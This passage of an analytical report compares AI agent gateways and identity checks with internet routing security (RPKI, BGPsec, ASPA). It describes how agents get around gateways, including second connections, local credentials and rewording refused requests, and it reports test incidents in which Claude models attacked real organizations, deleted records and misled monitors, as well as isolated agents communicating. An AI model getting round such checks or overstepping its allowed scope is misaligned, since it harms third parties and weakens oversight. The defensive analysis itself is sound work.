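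Koch and Wellbrock disagree, at least in their terminology, because they treat orchestration as the layer that applies controls while agents are working. But their orchestration layer includes tool permissions and approval gates as well as planning. The important question is which component can carry out an action, whatever that component is called. An orchestrator would answer Fatmi's main objection if it were the only component that could call the tools, but not if it sent plans to agents that had their own connections and credentials.

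Even a well-placed check works for only some rules. Koch and Wellbrock recommend enforcing a rule at runtime if the system can observe the event, the rule is clear enough to automate, and there is time to intervene. If a condition isn't met but the records are good enough to reconstruct what happened, they recommend a later audit. A 900-euro limit on the Lisbon trip meets all three conditions. A rule that the hotel chain must not share the guest's details with its contractors fails the first, because the company's gateway cannot detect the sharing.

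Pan and Hou make the boldest claim about placement, describing it as "architecturally impossible" to bypass the gateway in AgentRunner. Separate processes propose, review, execute and verify actions, and only the gateway, called the ToolGateway, can affect the outside world. It checks each call's format, the user's permissions, the part of the business the call affects and the call's risk, and it holds riskier calls until a person confirms them. It then checks for duplicates, executes the call and logs the result.

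In Pan and Hou's test, 0.5% of high-risk operations went ahead without review, compared with 12.8% for a single agent without these controls. This suggests that the system sends most risky operations to review. However, they report no attempt to bypass the ToolGateway, so the test does not show that bypass is impossible. They leave formal verification of the gateway's properties to future work.

### What has to be true for the gateway to hold

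Suppose the hotel agent can run code on its own machine, which has an open internet connection and stores the hotel chain's key in a settings file. The agent can then use that key to book directly, and the gateway never receives the call.

If the machine can connect only to the gateway, the agent loses this route. Removing the key is less effective on its own, because the agent can still reach services that don't require one, such as a public booking form. Neither measure protects files on the agent's machine, since deleting a file sends nothing over the network, so the operating system also has to confine the agent's programs. Tran and colleagues include file access among the actions their gateway intercepts, but a checkpoint on the network alone could not detect it.

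Fatmi acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if the check lies on every path to an action and the tools obey its decisions, and treats any path around the check as a deployment error. This makes the guarantee close to true by definition, since no action can avoid a check that lies on every path. Fatmi recommends but does not require issuing credentials only after approval, which would help make the guarantee true in practice.

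Fatmi's claim about local code is weaker. Fatmi allows the check to run inside the agent's own process and says the guarantees stay the same, but an agent that could run its own code in that process might reach the tools without the check. Fatmi does say that building the check into the agent's software assumes the integrity of the host machine, though that assumption is doubtful if the agent can run code there.

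Pan and Hou do not explain how their platform restricts network access, who holds the tools' credentials, or whether agents can run local code. Their claim is plausible if the agent that proposes actions can only produce text, which the ToolGateway then turns into calls. That may be enough for managing schedules and training materials, but the claim would be false for a coding agent with a command line and an open network connection. Whether anyone can bypass the gateway depends on the installation and has to be tested there.

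Google Cloud's gateway avoids part of the problem by covering outgoing calls only from agents on two of Google Cloud's own platforms, where the company controls more of the environment. Customers can also send this traffic through a private network with its own perimeter rules. However, the gateway does not govern calls to outside services from an agent that an employee installs on a laptop.

Tran and colleagues note that fixed rules work well when the company knows its agents in advance, but agents often start other agents while they work. A new agent can open another gap if it makes its first request before it has a sidecar.

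Network operators have a similar problem when a customer has more than one provider. In the 2019 leak, filtering Allegheny's announcements to DQE could not have stopped the announcements it sent to its other provider, Verizon. An agent with a second connection can similarly avoid its gateway. Unlike Allegheny's routers, the agent may choose the second connection because the gateway refused its request.

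### How much a partial gateway stops

Suppose 90% of a company's agent actions pass through the gateway, and the gateway stops 95% of the harmful actions it receives. If the harmful actions are random errors, spread evenly across all routes, the gateway stops this share of them:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%

Of the other 14.5%, 10 percentage points never reach the gateway and 4.5 get past it. A perfect filter would raise the total only to 90%, while sending 99% of actions through the existing filter would raise it to about 94%.

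These averages are useless if an agent chooses its own route, which it may do without being malicious. If it sends all its harmful actions through the uncovered 10%, the gateway stops none of them. Suppose instead that errors are at first spread evenly across all routes, but after half of the refusals the agents complete the same action by an uncovered route. The gateway then prevents only 42.75% of the harmful actions, even though it still refuses 95% of those it receives.

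Repeated attempts can also get past the filter itself. A fixed rule gives the same answer each time, but a filter that interprets language may respond differently when a request is reworded. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an agent that tries 14 versions has about a 51% chance of getting at least one through.

A company cannot calculate its coverage from the gateway's log alone, because the log lists only the calls that reached the gateway. It needs a second record from another source. For example, it could check the hotel chain's list of bookings for any that are missing from the log.

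Fatmi measures coverage as one minus the fraction of attempted actions that execute without a valid permit. The system scored 99.87% during deliberate bypass attempts and 99.93% without them. These figures come from artificial traffic on one machine, using tools that Fatmi had set up to require permits, so they are weak evidence of how much traffic avoids gateways in a working company. They are also hard to reconcile with Fatmi's finding that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded, because any score below 100% means that some actions executed without a permit.

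### A boundary that existed only on paper

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and secret information to retrieve. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so no technical control isolated the model.

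Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the test.

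Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A gateway that controlled every outgoing connection could have blocked the destinations involved, regardless of what the models believed or intended. The models' own judgment was a poor substitute for this control, as Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

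Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Tran and colleagues identify a similar weakness in their own design, where a check that takes its context from the agent can repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

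The incidents also show that harmful actions may not be spread evenly across routes. Anthropic built a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of its attempts, and two newer models behaved similarly in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems, but an agent that cannot finish its task within the boundary has a reason to look for a way around it. Boundaries between agents can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

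Agents that need the internet to do their work cannot be isolated from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions. No boundary had failed. A gateway would have had to distinguish the connections the test required from those it did not.

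Searching logs was a slow way to find the open connections. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including one from January that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found that incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. Trying to reach an outside address from each test environment before the first run would probably have exposed the misconfiguration.

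## Checking who may speak for an address or an agent

A gateway that receives every call must establish who is calling before it can apply its rules, because an agent that impersonated another would get that agent's permissions. Network operators had the same problem with route announcements. They built the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) to fix it, but RPKI covers only who may originate a given block of addresses. Thousands of networks now use its records to accept or reject routes automatically.

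### From the registry to the router

Networks get their addresses, directly or through a provider, from five regional registries: AFRINIC, APNIC, ARIN, LACNIC and RIPE NCC. Each registry already records who holds which addresses in its region, so it is the natural party to vouch for a holder. RPKI turns those records into signed statements. The signer signs each one with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

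Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues (2025), in *A first look at common RPKI publication practices*, describe how a holder's statement reaches the networks that rely on it. With the router's part added, the steps are:

1. Each registry holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. Network operators load the five public keys into their checking software and trust them without further proof, which makes the registries the roots of the system.
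2. The registry signs a certificate that ties an address block to its holder's key. The holder can let the registry manage that key and sign on its behalf, or run its own certificate authority.
3. The holder signs a ROA for the prefix. The ROA's optional limit on how small a block the AS may announce is called the maximum length, because a smaller block has a longer prefix.
4. The holder or the registry publishes the ROA in a repository, with a list of everything the repository should contain and a list of what the signer has revoked.
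5. Each network runs a validator, a program that downloads the repositories every ten minutes or so. It follows each signature back to one of the five keys and discards anything that fails the check or has expired.
6. The validator reduces the remaining ROAs to a plain table and sends it to the network's routers, which compare each incoming announcement with the table.

At the end of 2025 the system contained 344,209 ROAs, which produced 787,737 distinct table rows, according to APNIC (2026). Müller-Brus and colleagues counted 100 repositories, but the five registries' own servers distributed about 91% of the rows.

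The validator does all the cryptography, so the router only has to do a simple lookup. *BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013), the standard for that lookup, gives the whole procedure in about two dozen lines of pseudo-code. This is close to the small, fully testable mechanism that Anderson wanted, although the validator is a much larger program.

### The rule and its three results

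Each row of the table contains a prefix, a maximum length and an AS number. If the holder set no maximum length, it equals the length of the prefix. Mohapatra and colleagues define two relations between a row and an announced route. A row *covers* the route if the announced prefix is the same as the row's prefix or lies inside it. A row *matches* the route if it covers it and also permits its length and its origin, which is the last number in the AS path. For a row with prefix length ℓ, maximum length m and AS number a, a route inside that block with length n and origin o matches when

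ℓ ≤ n ≤ m and o = a

The router then gives the route one of three results:

- Valid: at least one row matches the route.
- Invalid: at least one row covers the route, but none matches it.
- Not found: no row covers the route.

Suppose a holder has published a single ROA, which lets AS64500 originate 203.0.113.0/24 but not longer prefixes within it. AS64501 is an unrelated network. The rule classifies four possible announcements as follows.

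| Announcement | Length allowed? | Origin in the path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.0/24 from AS64500 | Yes | 64500 | Valid |
| 203.0.113.0/24 from AS64501 | Yes | 64501 | Invalid |
| 203.0.113.0/25 from AS64500 | No | 64500 | Invalid |
| 203.0.113.0/24 from AS64501, with AS64500 forged as its origin | Yes | 64500 | Valid |

The ROA covers all four, but not the larger block 203.0.112.0/22, so a route for that block would be classified as "not found" no matter who announced it.

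The /25 fails validation even though it comes from the right network. An operator that splits a block to steer traffic without updating the ROA makes its own routes invalid. YouTube's emergency /25s in 2008 would also have failed under a ROA with a maximum length of /24.

The forged route passes because ROV checks only the last number in the path. AS64501 has put 64500 there and its own number in front. A genuine route that AS64500 had sent to AS64501 would have the same path. ROV therefore establishes that AS64500 is authorized to originate the block, but not that it did. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledged this in the standard, which recommends thinking of ROV mainly as protection against misconfiguration. The Softaculous attacker used the same gap. Closing it requires signed records about the rest of the path.

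A tight maximum length still limits what a forger can gain. The forged /24 is no more specific than the genuine /24, and its path is at least one network longer than it would be if AS64501 were the true origin, so many networks will keep the genuine route. A looser ROA, like Hetzner's, would have let the forger announce a more specific prefix with no competing route.

Address space that nobody announces has the same weakness. If a holder publishes a ROA naming its own AS for an unused block, a forger can announce the block with that AS as the origin and get a valid result. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list suggested that the holder instead publish one ROA that names AS0, a number no network can use, for its entire space, and separate ROAs for the parts it announces. The AS0 ROA covers every route in the space but matches none, so any announcement of the unused parts is invalid. The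 routes in use remain valid because one matching ROA is enough.

Validation labels a route, but Mohapatra and colleagues forbid routers to drop the route because of that label unless an operator has configured them to. Operators who use ROV generally reject invalid routes and accept those that are not found. They have little choice about accepting routes that are not found, since roughly 40% of prefixes still had no ROA in December 2025. When a ROA expires, its routes usually change from valid to not found, so traffic continues without the protection.

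### How far invalid routes still travel

Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, measured the effect with Job Snijders, an internet engineer. They used Routeviews, a public archive of routing tables from vantage points around the world, to count how many vantage points held each invalid route. In 2022 they concluded that invalid status cut a route's spread by between half and two-thirds. Monthly counts from January 2022 to April 2024 showed a further decline, from an average of 82.5 vantage points per invalid route to 62.5, a drop of 24%.

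These averages are noisy, because the set of invalid routes changes from month to month and a route's spread depends heavily on which providers carry it. The analysis also left out any route seen at fewer than ten vantage points, to avoid counting purely internal routes. But RIPE NCC and Snijders each keep some routes invalid for testing, and the spread of those routes declined as well. Madory credits most of the decline to the largest backbone providers. In April 2024 one of them, Zayo, started to reject invalid routes from its customers, which left only one of the largest providers still accepting them.

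A routing table gives a packet's next step but not where the packet ends up. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, traced packets using traceroutes, which list the routers along a path. They ran 169.5 million from 1,811 networks between 10 April and 6 July 2026, targeting 2,764 prefixes with invalid announcements, all in IPv6, the newer addressing scheme.

The outcome depended on whether another route existed. In the round of 30 June, about 25% of traceroutes headed for the invalid origin when there was no alternative. The others gave no clear direction, and many stopped early. After 25 of these prefixes became valid, the researchers repeated the traceroutes, and 91% of those that had given no direction now headed for the origin, so filtering had probably been stopping them. When a valid or not-found alternative existed, fewer than 10% of traceroutes went only toward the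 invalid origin.

One large network can change these numbers noticeably. Angola Cables, which carries traffic for networks around the world, appears to have tightened its filtering on 29 April. Before that date, the researchers saw traffic toward an invalid origin for 45% of the prefixes they observed through the company's network. This fell to 20% the next day and averaged 5% after 6 May.

Many of the invalid routes that networks still use appear to be administrative errors. Tian and colleagues found 85 prefixes for which more than half of the measured networks sent traffic to the invalid origin, and 80 of these had no alternative route. In 39 cases the right network was announcing a longer prefix than its ROA allowed, and in 28 the announcing network belonged to the same organization as the authorized one. Among all prefixes without alternatives, those with such innocent explanations drew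 traffic from 30% of networks on average, against 10% for the rest. Where alternatives existed, both groups drew traffic from just under 5%. The researchers suspect that some operators accept invalid routes when rejecting them would cut off a legitimate destination. Operators of agent gateways can expect the same pressure to make exceptions, since a strict rule also blocks honest colleagues whose permissions are out of date.

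Neither study measures how often validation stops attackers. A route with a forged origin is classed as valid if the ROA permits its length, so neither study would count it as invalid.

### What an agent's identity would have to contain

RPKI needs to verify only one kind of claim, that a certain AS may originate a certain prefix. But the hotel chain that receives a booking request in the Lisbon example may want to know which company runs the agent, which employee the agent is acting for, what model it uses and what it has permission to do.

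*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among three tools. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law recognizes, much as a license plate links a car to a driver. Certification attaches claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how far it may act without approval, and lets others check and revoke those claims. An agent ID is a unique identifier that can carry the bindings and certificates.

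The ID belongs to an *instance*, one running copy of an agent with its own user, history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same agent can work for different people and behave differently, so a counterparty may have reason to accept one and refuse the other.

For the hotel booking, a full credential might look like this.

| Claim | Who could vouch for it | What a gateway could refuse |
|---|---|---|
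| Operator: the employee's company | An authority that both companies accept | Agents from companies without a contract |
| User: this employee | The company's login system | Bookings for people who have left the company |
| Model: its name and version | The inference provider or an auditor | Models that the hotel chain has not approved |
| Permissions: one room, up to 400 euros, before 31 March | The company, with the employee's consent | Larger sums, other purchases, calls in April |

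The hotel chain may not need the employee's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only if something goes wrong, as internet providers disclose a customer's details in a criminal investigation. This would also reduce the risk that compulsory identification exposes whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

The company can vouch for its own employees and budgets, because it decides both. Its claims about the model or its safety are harder to trust, since the hotel chain cannot check them and the company may have an interest in exaggerating. An outside certifier would help only if it verified the claims. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy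 than sites without it. If nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will behave safely, certifying that it will gives a false sense of security.

NIST, the US standards agency, has taken up the question of agent identity but has not settled it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly asked questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from February. They asked what information is essential to an agent's identity, whether that identity should last only for one task, how an organization should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how it should tie the agent to a human who can approve its actions. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session in November, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

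The project starts with agents inside a single enterprise, and Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage. This order is sensible because an enterprise controls both the agents and the systems they use, but it means the first guidance will not cover the hotel chain's problem.

Workable methods exist for checking an agent's identity inside an enterprise. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, reports that standards bodies mostly treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software, rather than as a user. The SPIFFE framework gives each workload a name within a trust domain, such as the company, and a signed credential to prove it. The gateway can then check the credential on every call. Some designs also include in the credential the identity of the person or organization that owns the agent.

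Much current practice is cruder. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on the comments, describes users giving agents their passwords, so nobody can tell from a log whether the user or the agent acted. Other agents use API keys that work for months, which don't prove identity because anyone who obtains a key can use it. The post recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, with narrow permissions and a link to the user or system that operates it.

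### How MCP and A2A identify the parties

The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to authenticate callers. In March 2025 the protocol adopted OAuth 2.1, a standard way for a person to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

Suppose the hotel chain offers its booking tool through an MCP server. The client, which is the software that runs the agent, identifies itself to an authorization server and gives a return address. The employee logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends a one-time code to the return address, and the client exchanges the code for a token, which it attaches to later calls. The hotel chain can then refuse any call whose token has expired, came from the wrong issuer or does not permit the action.

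This process records that the employee agreed to let a certain client act, but it does not identify the model. Chan and colleagues add that each OAuth token is specific to one service, so the tokens cannot be used to link an agent's activity at the hotel with its activity at the airline, or a sub-agent with the agent that created it.

The client also has to get an identity, which is awkward when it has never dealt with the server before. A developer or user can register the client by hand, but this becomes impractical with tens of thousands of servers. Dynamic client registration automates the process by having the client send its details to the authorization server, which returns an identifier. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), deprecates this method and keeps it only for compatibility with older systems.

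The replacement identifies a client by a web address that leads to a document with the client's details. According to the Model Context Protocol project's proposal, this lets servers trust clients they have no previous relationship with. This is a little closer to a ROA, because only someone who controls the address can publish the document there. But anyone can buy a new domain name in minutes, and a domain name is only as secure as the systems that connect it to a server, as the Softaculous attack showed.

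The same revision tightens how clients handle credentials. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that a client must now check the issuer of an authorization response if the response names one, and must use each credential only with the authorization server that issued it. Both rules make it harder to use a response or credential obtained in one relationship to gain access in another. Tabata stresses that neither idea is new to OAuth.

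In A2A, an agent first identifies itself through its agent card. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, its skills and the addresses where it accepts messages. The provider's name and a signature are optional. If a card is signed, the recipient is supposed to verify the signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from a gateway vendor, notes that the operator must still decide which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is revoked.

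In a normal check, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes it, the recipient downloads the key from a location given in the signature itself, so an impostor could sign a card, point to its own key and pass the mathematical test. The signature is evidence of identity only if the recipient has an independent reason to connect the key with the hotel chain. In RPKI, the registries' certificates supply that connection.

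### Servers that register anyone

The weakness of dynamic registration also appears in practice. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers by using two search engines for internet-connected devices to find possible MCP servers, then contacting each one to check that it responded correctly. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and 30%, or 2,428 servers, used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

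The closer study focused on the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration. After removing duplicates, broken servers and servers behind strict corporate access controls, the researchers had 119 they could test from start to finish. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking anyone else's data.

Of these 119 servers, 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in client registration. On 114 of them, an anonymous party could register a client with any return address. If that party persuaded a user to approve the client's request, the one-time code would go to that address, and the party could gain access to the user's account. Twelve servers accepted client identifiers that nobody had registered. All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 flaws in total.

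The 96.6% figure covers only public servers that offered dynamic registration and that outsiders could test, about 1.5% of the live servers Zhou and colleagues found. It is weak evidence about servers inside companies, and the 316 servers excluded from the study by their strict access controls may well be more secure in general. The study appeared in May 2026, before the specification deprecated dynamic registration. Still, the result is so uniform within this group that carelessness by individual developers cannot fully explain it. Zhou and colleagues think many developers used dynamic registration because ready-made OAuth software included it, and then added no checks.

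The routing equivalent would be a registry that issued ROAs to anyone who applied, without checking whether they held the addresses. The signatures would be correct and routers would apply the rule as intended, but a valid result would not show that the address holder had authorized the network to announce the route.

### Why agents are harder to identify than addresses

RPKI could build on an existing hierarchy in which every address block has a place and a registry records its one holder. Nobody can make a second 203.0.113.0/24, and a network that wants more addresses has to get them from a registry or from someone who already has them. Routers also deliver packets by address, so a statement about a block always concerns the same traffic.

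No registry allocates agents the way registries allocate internet addresses. Each company can act as the root of trust for its own agents, and its gateway can refuse any agent without a credential. Internet operators can't be that strict with routes that RPKI classes as "not found". A hotel chain that refused every outside agent without a credential would turn away most of them. Companies could agree to rely on domain names or business registers to check outside agents, but these identify the company behind an agent rather than the agent itself. That is enough for some purposes. RPKI is useful even though it identifies the responsible network and not the engineer who configured the router.

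Copying is a more serious problem. An operator can start a thousand instances of an agent in a minute, and if they share a key, a gateway cannot tell them apart or revoke one without revoking all. Giving each instance its own short-lived credential solves this for a careful operator, but a careless or hostile one can still discard an agent with a bad record and restart it under a new name. Chan and colleagues also warn of Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many false identities to manipulate a system such as an online vote. Tying every agent to a legal person makes new identities harder to obtain, provided that someone checks the legal person.

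An agent's operator can also replace its model, rewrite its instructions or add tools without changing its name or key. Where a model router chooses the model, the claim "this agent uses model X" could be true for one request and false for the next. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) observes that ordinary key-based authentication guarantees neither who is operating an agent nor what code it runs. The paper proposes treating the program itself as the identity, with a cryptographic proof that this exact program ran, and reports a working prototype. Such a proof would expose a substituted program, but it would probably not cover a model that an inference provider runs on another machine unless the provider supplied its own proof.

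Even if a credential correctly identified the operator, user, program and model, the hotel chain could not tell from it what the agent was about to do. *AI Identity* notes that the same prompt can lead an agent to materially different actions on different occasions, so nobody can recognize an agent by its behavior or predict its behavior from its name. Anthropic knew which models it was testing when they broke into real systems. If planted text on a travel website caused the employee's agent to book the wrong room, its credential would still be accurate and the identity check would pass. The 400-euro limit would cap the loss, and the hotel chain would know whom to contact afterward.

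## Checking the whole path and what lies beyond the next hop

ROV checks the network at the far end of a route but not the networks in between. In 2026, attackers used this gap against Chinese carriers. A company that hands a task to an agent has a similar problem. It can verify that agent, but not the other agents and model hosts the task reaches later.

### False origins, then false paths

BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs the attack from public routing archives. From 10 June to 7 July, two networks, AS402425 and AS198474, falsely claimed to be the origin of 13 /24s inside the address space of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. Each /24 was more specific than the carrier's own block, so it attracted traffic wherever routers accepted it. The median announcement lasted 5.5 minutes. No ROA covered any of the 13 blocks, so ROV could not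 reject the false routes. By November, ROAs covered 12 of them and would have made the same announcements invalid.

The attackers changed their approach on 19 July. One path from that day was 852 41095 402425 4837. The last number belongs to China Unicom, the rightful origin, and 41095 belongs to the network IPTP. The link between AS402425 and China Unicom was false, and it made AS402425 look like a normal step on the way to China Unicom. ROV did not catch this because the origin was correct.

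The second phase was also much larger. On its first day, it involved six China Unicom blocks with about 1.44 million addresses in total, compared with 256 addresses for each /24 in June. The snapshot for 1 August contained forged paths for 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. The number later fell from 225 to 76, and the forged paths disappeared after 14 October. BGPKIT treats these counts as minimums because it took only one snapshot a day from a single collector.

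China's national internet emergency center reported on 20 October that the attackers used false short paths to attract traffic, then altered DNS answers as they passed through AS402425. Users in several provinces ended up on gambling sites. CGTN's *Forged internet 'road signs' send users to gambling sites* (2026) notes that the attackers did not have to infect anyone's device. The emergency center also found that a US company had registered AS402425 with ARIN, the North American registry, in April. The network therefore had a genuine identity even though its claims about other networks were false.

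BGPKIT first searched for routes that named either of the two networks as the origin, and wrongly concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July. It found the second phase only when it searched the whole path.

### Signing every hop

BGPsec, a security extension to BGP published in 2017, makes each network sign the route it passes on. When the university's network, AS64500, announces its block to AS64501, it signs both the block and the name of the recipient. AS64501 adds its own signature, which covers what it received and names the next recipient, AS64502. AS64502 can check both signatures using keys that RPKI certificates tie to the two networks. With BGPsec, AS402425 could not have forged its link to China Unicom, because it would have needed a China Unicom signature that named AS402425 as the recipient.

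This guarantee requires every network on the path to use BGPsec. If AS64501 does not, AS64500 has to send it an ordinary announcement, and AS64502 receives nothing it can verify. A nonparticipant later in the path has the same effect, because the last participating network before it must remove the signatures before passing the route on. As long as most networks do not sign routes, the others have to accept unsigned ones, so a forger can send an unsigned route.

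BGPsec would not stop route leaks either. In a leak, each network did pass the route to the next one, so all the signatures are valid.

*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) examines how much protection a partly adopted system would provide. The researchers used a map of the internet's business relationships to simulate attacks, assuming that origin validation already worked everywhere. The attacker claimed a direct link to the victim, much as AS402425 did, and they measured how many networks still chose a route to the real destination. They also drew on a survey of 100 network operators about how they would rank a secure path against business relationships and path length. The operators most often ranked it third.

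With origin validation alone, about 60% of networks on average kept a route to the real destination. If operators ranked security third, path signing could add at most about 15 percentage points, whichever networks adopted it. The limit rose to about 29 points if they ranked security second, ahead of path length.

The gains were small partly because many networks were already safe, since the genuine route was shorter or came from a preferred neighbor. Signatures could not protect some others, because a network could still switch from a provider's signed route to a customer's unsigned false one, since customers pay for traffic and providers charge for it. Signatures protect only operators willing to give up a cheaper or shorter route for a signed one.

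Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* reports that BGPsec remained essentially undeployed nine years after its publication, and attributes this to the burden of signing at every hop.

### Listing providers instead

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) requires much less of each network. An operator signs a list of its providers and publishes it in RPKI, and other networks compare the paths they receive with these lists. BGP announcements do not need to change. The comparison tests whether a path is valley-free, meaning that it climbs from customer to provider, crosses between peers at most once, and then descends from provider to customer.

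Suppose a small company, AS64510, buys internet access from both AS64501 and AS64502. It learns the university's route from AS64501 and wrongly passes it to AS64502, which announces it to another customer, AS64504. The path that AS64504 receives is:

64502 64510 64501 64500

The route went up from the university to AS64501, down to the company, and up again to AS64502. If the networks involved have published their lists, AS64504 can detect this in three steps.

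1. It starts at the origin and follows the climb. AS64500 lists AS64501 as a provider, so the climb continues. AS64501 does not list AS64510, so the climb ends there, after two networks. Call this number *u*, so u = 2.
2. It starts again at the near end and works backward along the final descent. For the descent to include AS64510, AS64502 would have to list the company as its provider, which it does not. The descent therefore contains only AS64502, so d = 1.
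3. It adds the two numbers and compares the total with the number of networks in the path, N. A proper path needs u + d ≥ N. Here 2 + 1 = 3, but N = 4, so the path is invalid.

The company is the only network in neither the climb nor the descent. If AS64501 and AS64502 were peers and exchanged the route directly, the path would be 64502 64501 64500. The climb would still contain two networks and the descent one, but N would be 3, so the path would pass.

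AS64502 could have caught the leak earlier and with less information. A route received from a customer should have passed from customer to provider at every step, so AS64501's list alone would have shown that something was wrong. By the same reasoning, IPTP could have used a list from China Unicom to reject the forged path if AS402425 was IPTP's customer or peer.

The network at fault does not need to publish anything in either example, which is a considerable advantage over BGPsec. But if AS64501 had no list, AS64502 could not tell whether the company was one of AS64501's providers. The check would return "unknown", and an operator would probably have to accept the route, as with prefixes that have no ROA. Another limitation is that ASPA records providers but not peers. A dishonest provider can therefore invent a peering link with another network and announce the resulting path to its own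 customers without failing the check.

Adoption is low but rising quickly. APNIC counted 87 networks with ASPA records at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later, and put the share at about 0.5% in early 2026. Ipregistry cites figures from the network company Hurricane Electric showing that 2,229 of 87,892 networks (2.54%) had published a record by 26 July 2026. These figures do not show how many networks use the records to reject routes.

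The standard was still unfinished in early 2026. APNIC described it as close to the working group's last call, a final round of review, with publication possible late in the year. Several open-source routing projects could already perform the check. Antonio Prado, whose analysis Ipregistry summarizes, estimates that ASPA could cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%, but only if it is widely adopted.

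### Passing authority from agent to agent

BGPsec and ASPA both check a list of networks that travels with the route, but an agent's task carries no such list unless someone adds one.

Suppose the company's hotel agent, A, asks the hotel chain's agent, B, to book the Lisbon room. B then asks a payment firm's agent, C, to charge a deposit to the company's account. The company's bank needs to know whether C's authority comes from A. A signed delegation token could show this.

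1. A signs a statement that whoever holds B's key may book one room in Lisbon for up to 400 euros, before 31 March.
2. B adds a statement that whoever holds C's key may charge up to 100 euros as a deposit for that booking. B signs it with the key that A named.
3. C sends both statements to the bank and proves that it holds the key that B named.
4. The bank checks the signatures in order, starting with A's, and applies the limits in both statements.

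The last step prevents authority from growing as it is passed along. If B had written 1,000 euros instead of 100, the bank would still refuse any charge above A's limit of 400. A could also forbid further delegation, and the bank would then refuse C altogether. The bank doesn't need to know B or C in advance, because it can follow the signatures back to a company it already trusts.

Like BGPsec, the token works only if everyone in the chain uses it. If B pays the deposit from its own account with the payment firm and bills the company later, C and its bank see only B. A's limits then have no effect on that payment, although the company can still dispute the bill.

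The token also controls authority but not information. A's message to B contains the employee's name and travel dates, which B needs to make the booking. The token can't stop B from copying them into a prompt for an outside model, and B may have a legitimate reason to do so.

Because only the message to B and the reply pass through the company's gateway, the company cannot tell whether B involved C, which model B used, where that model ran, or whether anyone kept a copy. The company could ask B for signed receipts from every agent and provider that handled the task, but B could leave some out. To find the missing ones, the company would need evidence that does not come from B.

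### Two million prompts with alarms inside

In 2026, security researchers gathered this kind of evidence about model routers. A customer of OpenRouter, a large model router, deals with one company, but an outside inference provider runs the model and may forward the request to another company. The customer can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which means nobody should routinely store the prompt or the response after processing.

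*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of whether prompts stay where they should. Between July and November 2026, Moore, chief research officer at the cybersecurity firm Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique links and bait credentials. The bait included working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that logged every attempt to use them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that each secret existed in only one prompt, so any use of it showed that someone had read that prompt. The team could then identify the model, router and privacy setting involved.

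The researchers also traced the companies behind each router. Some systems revealed their addresses by fetching a linked image, and error messages exposed others. Moore compares the method to traceroute. The team traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

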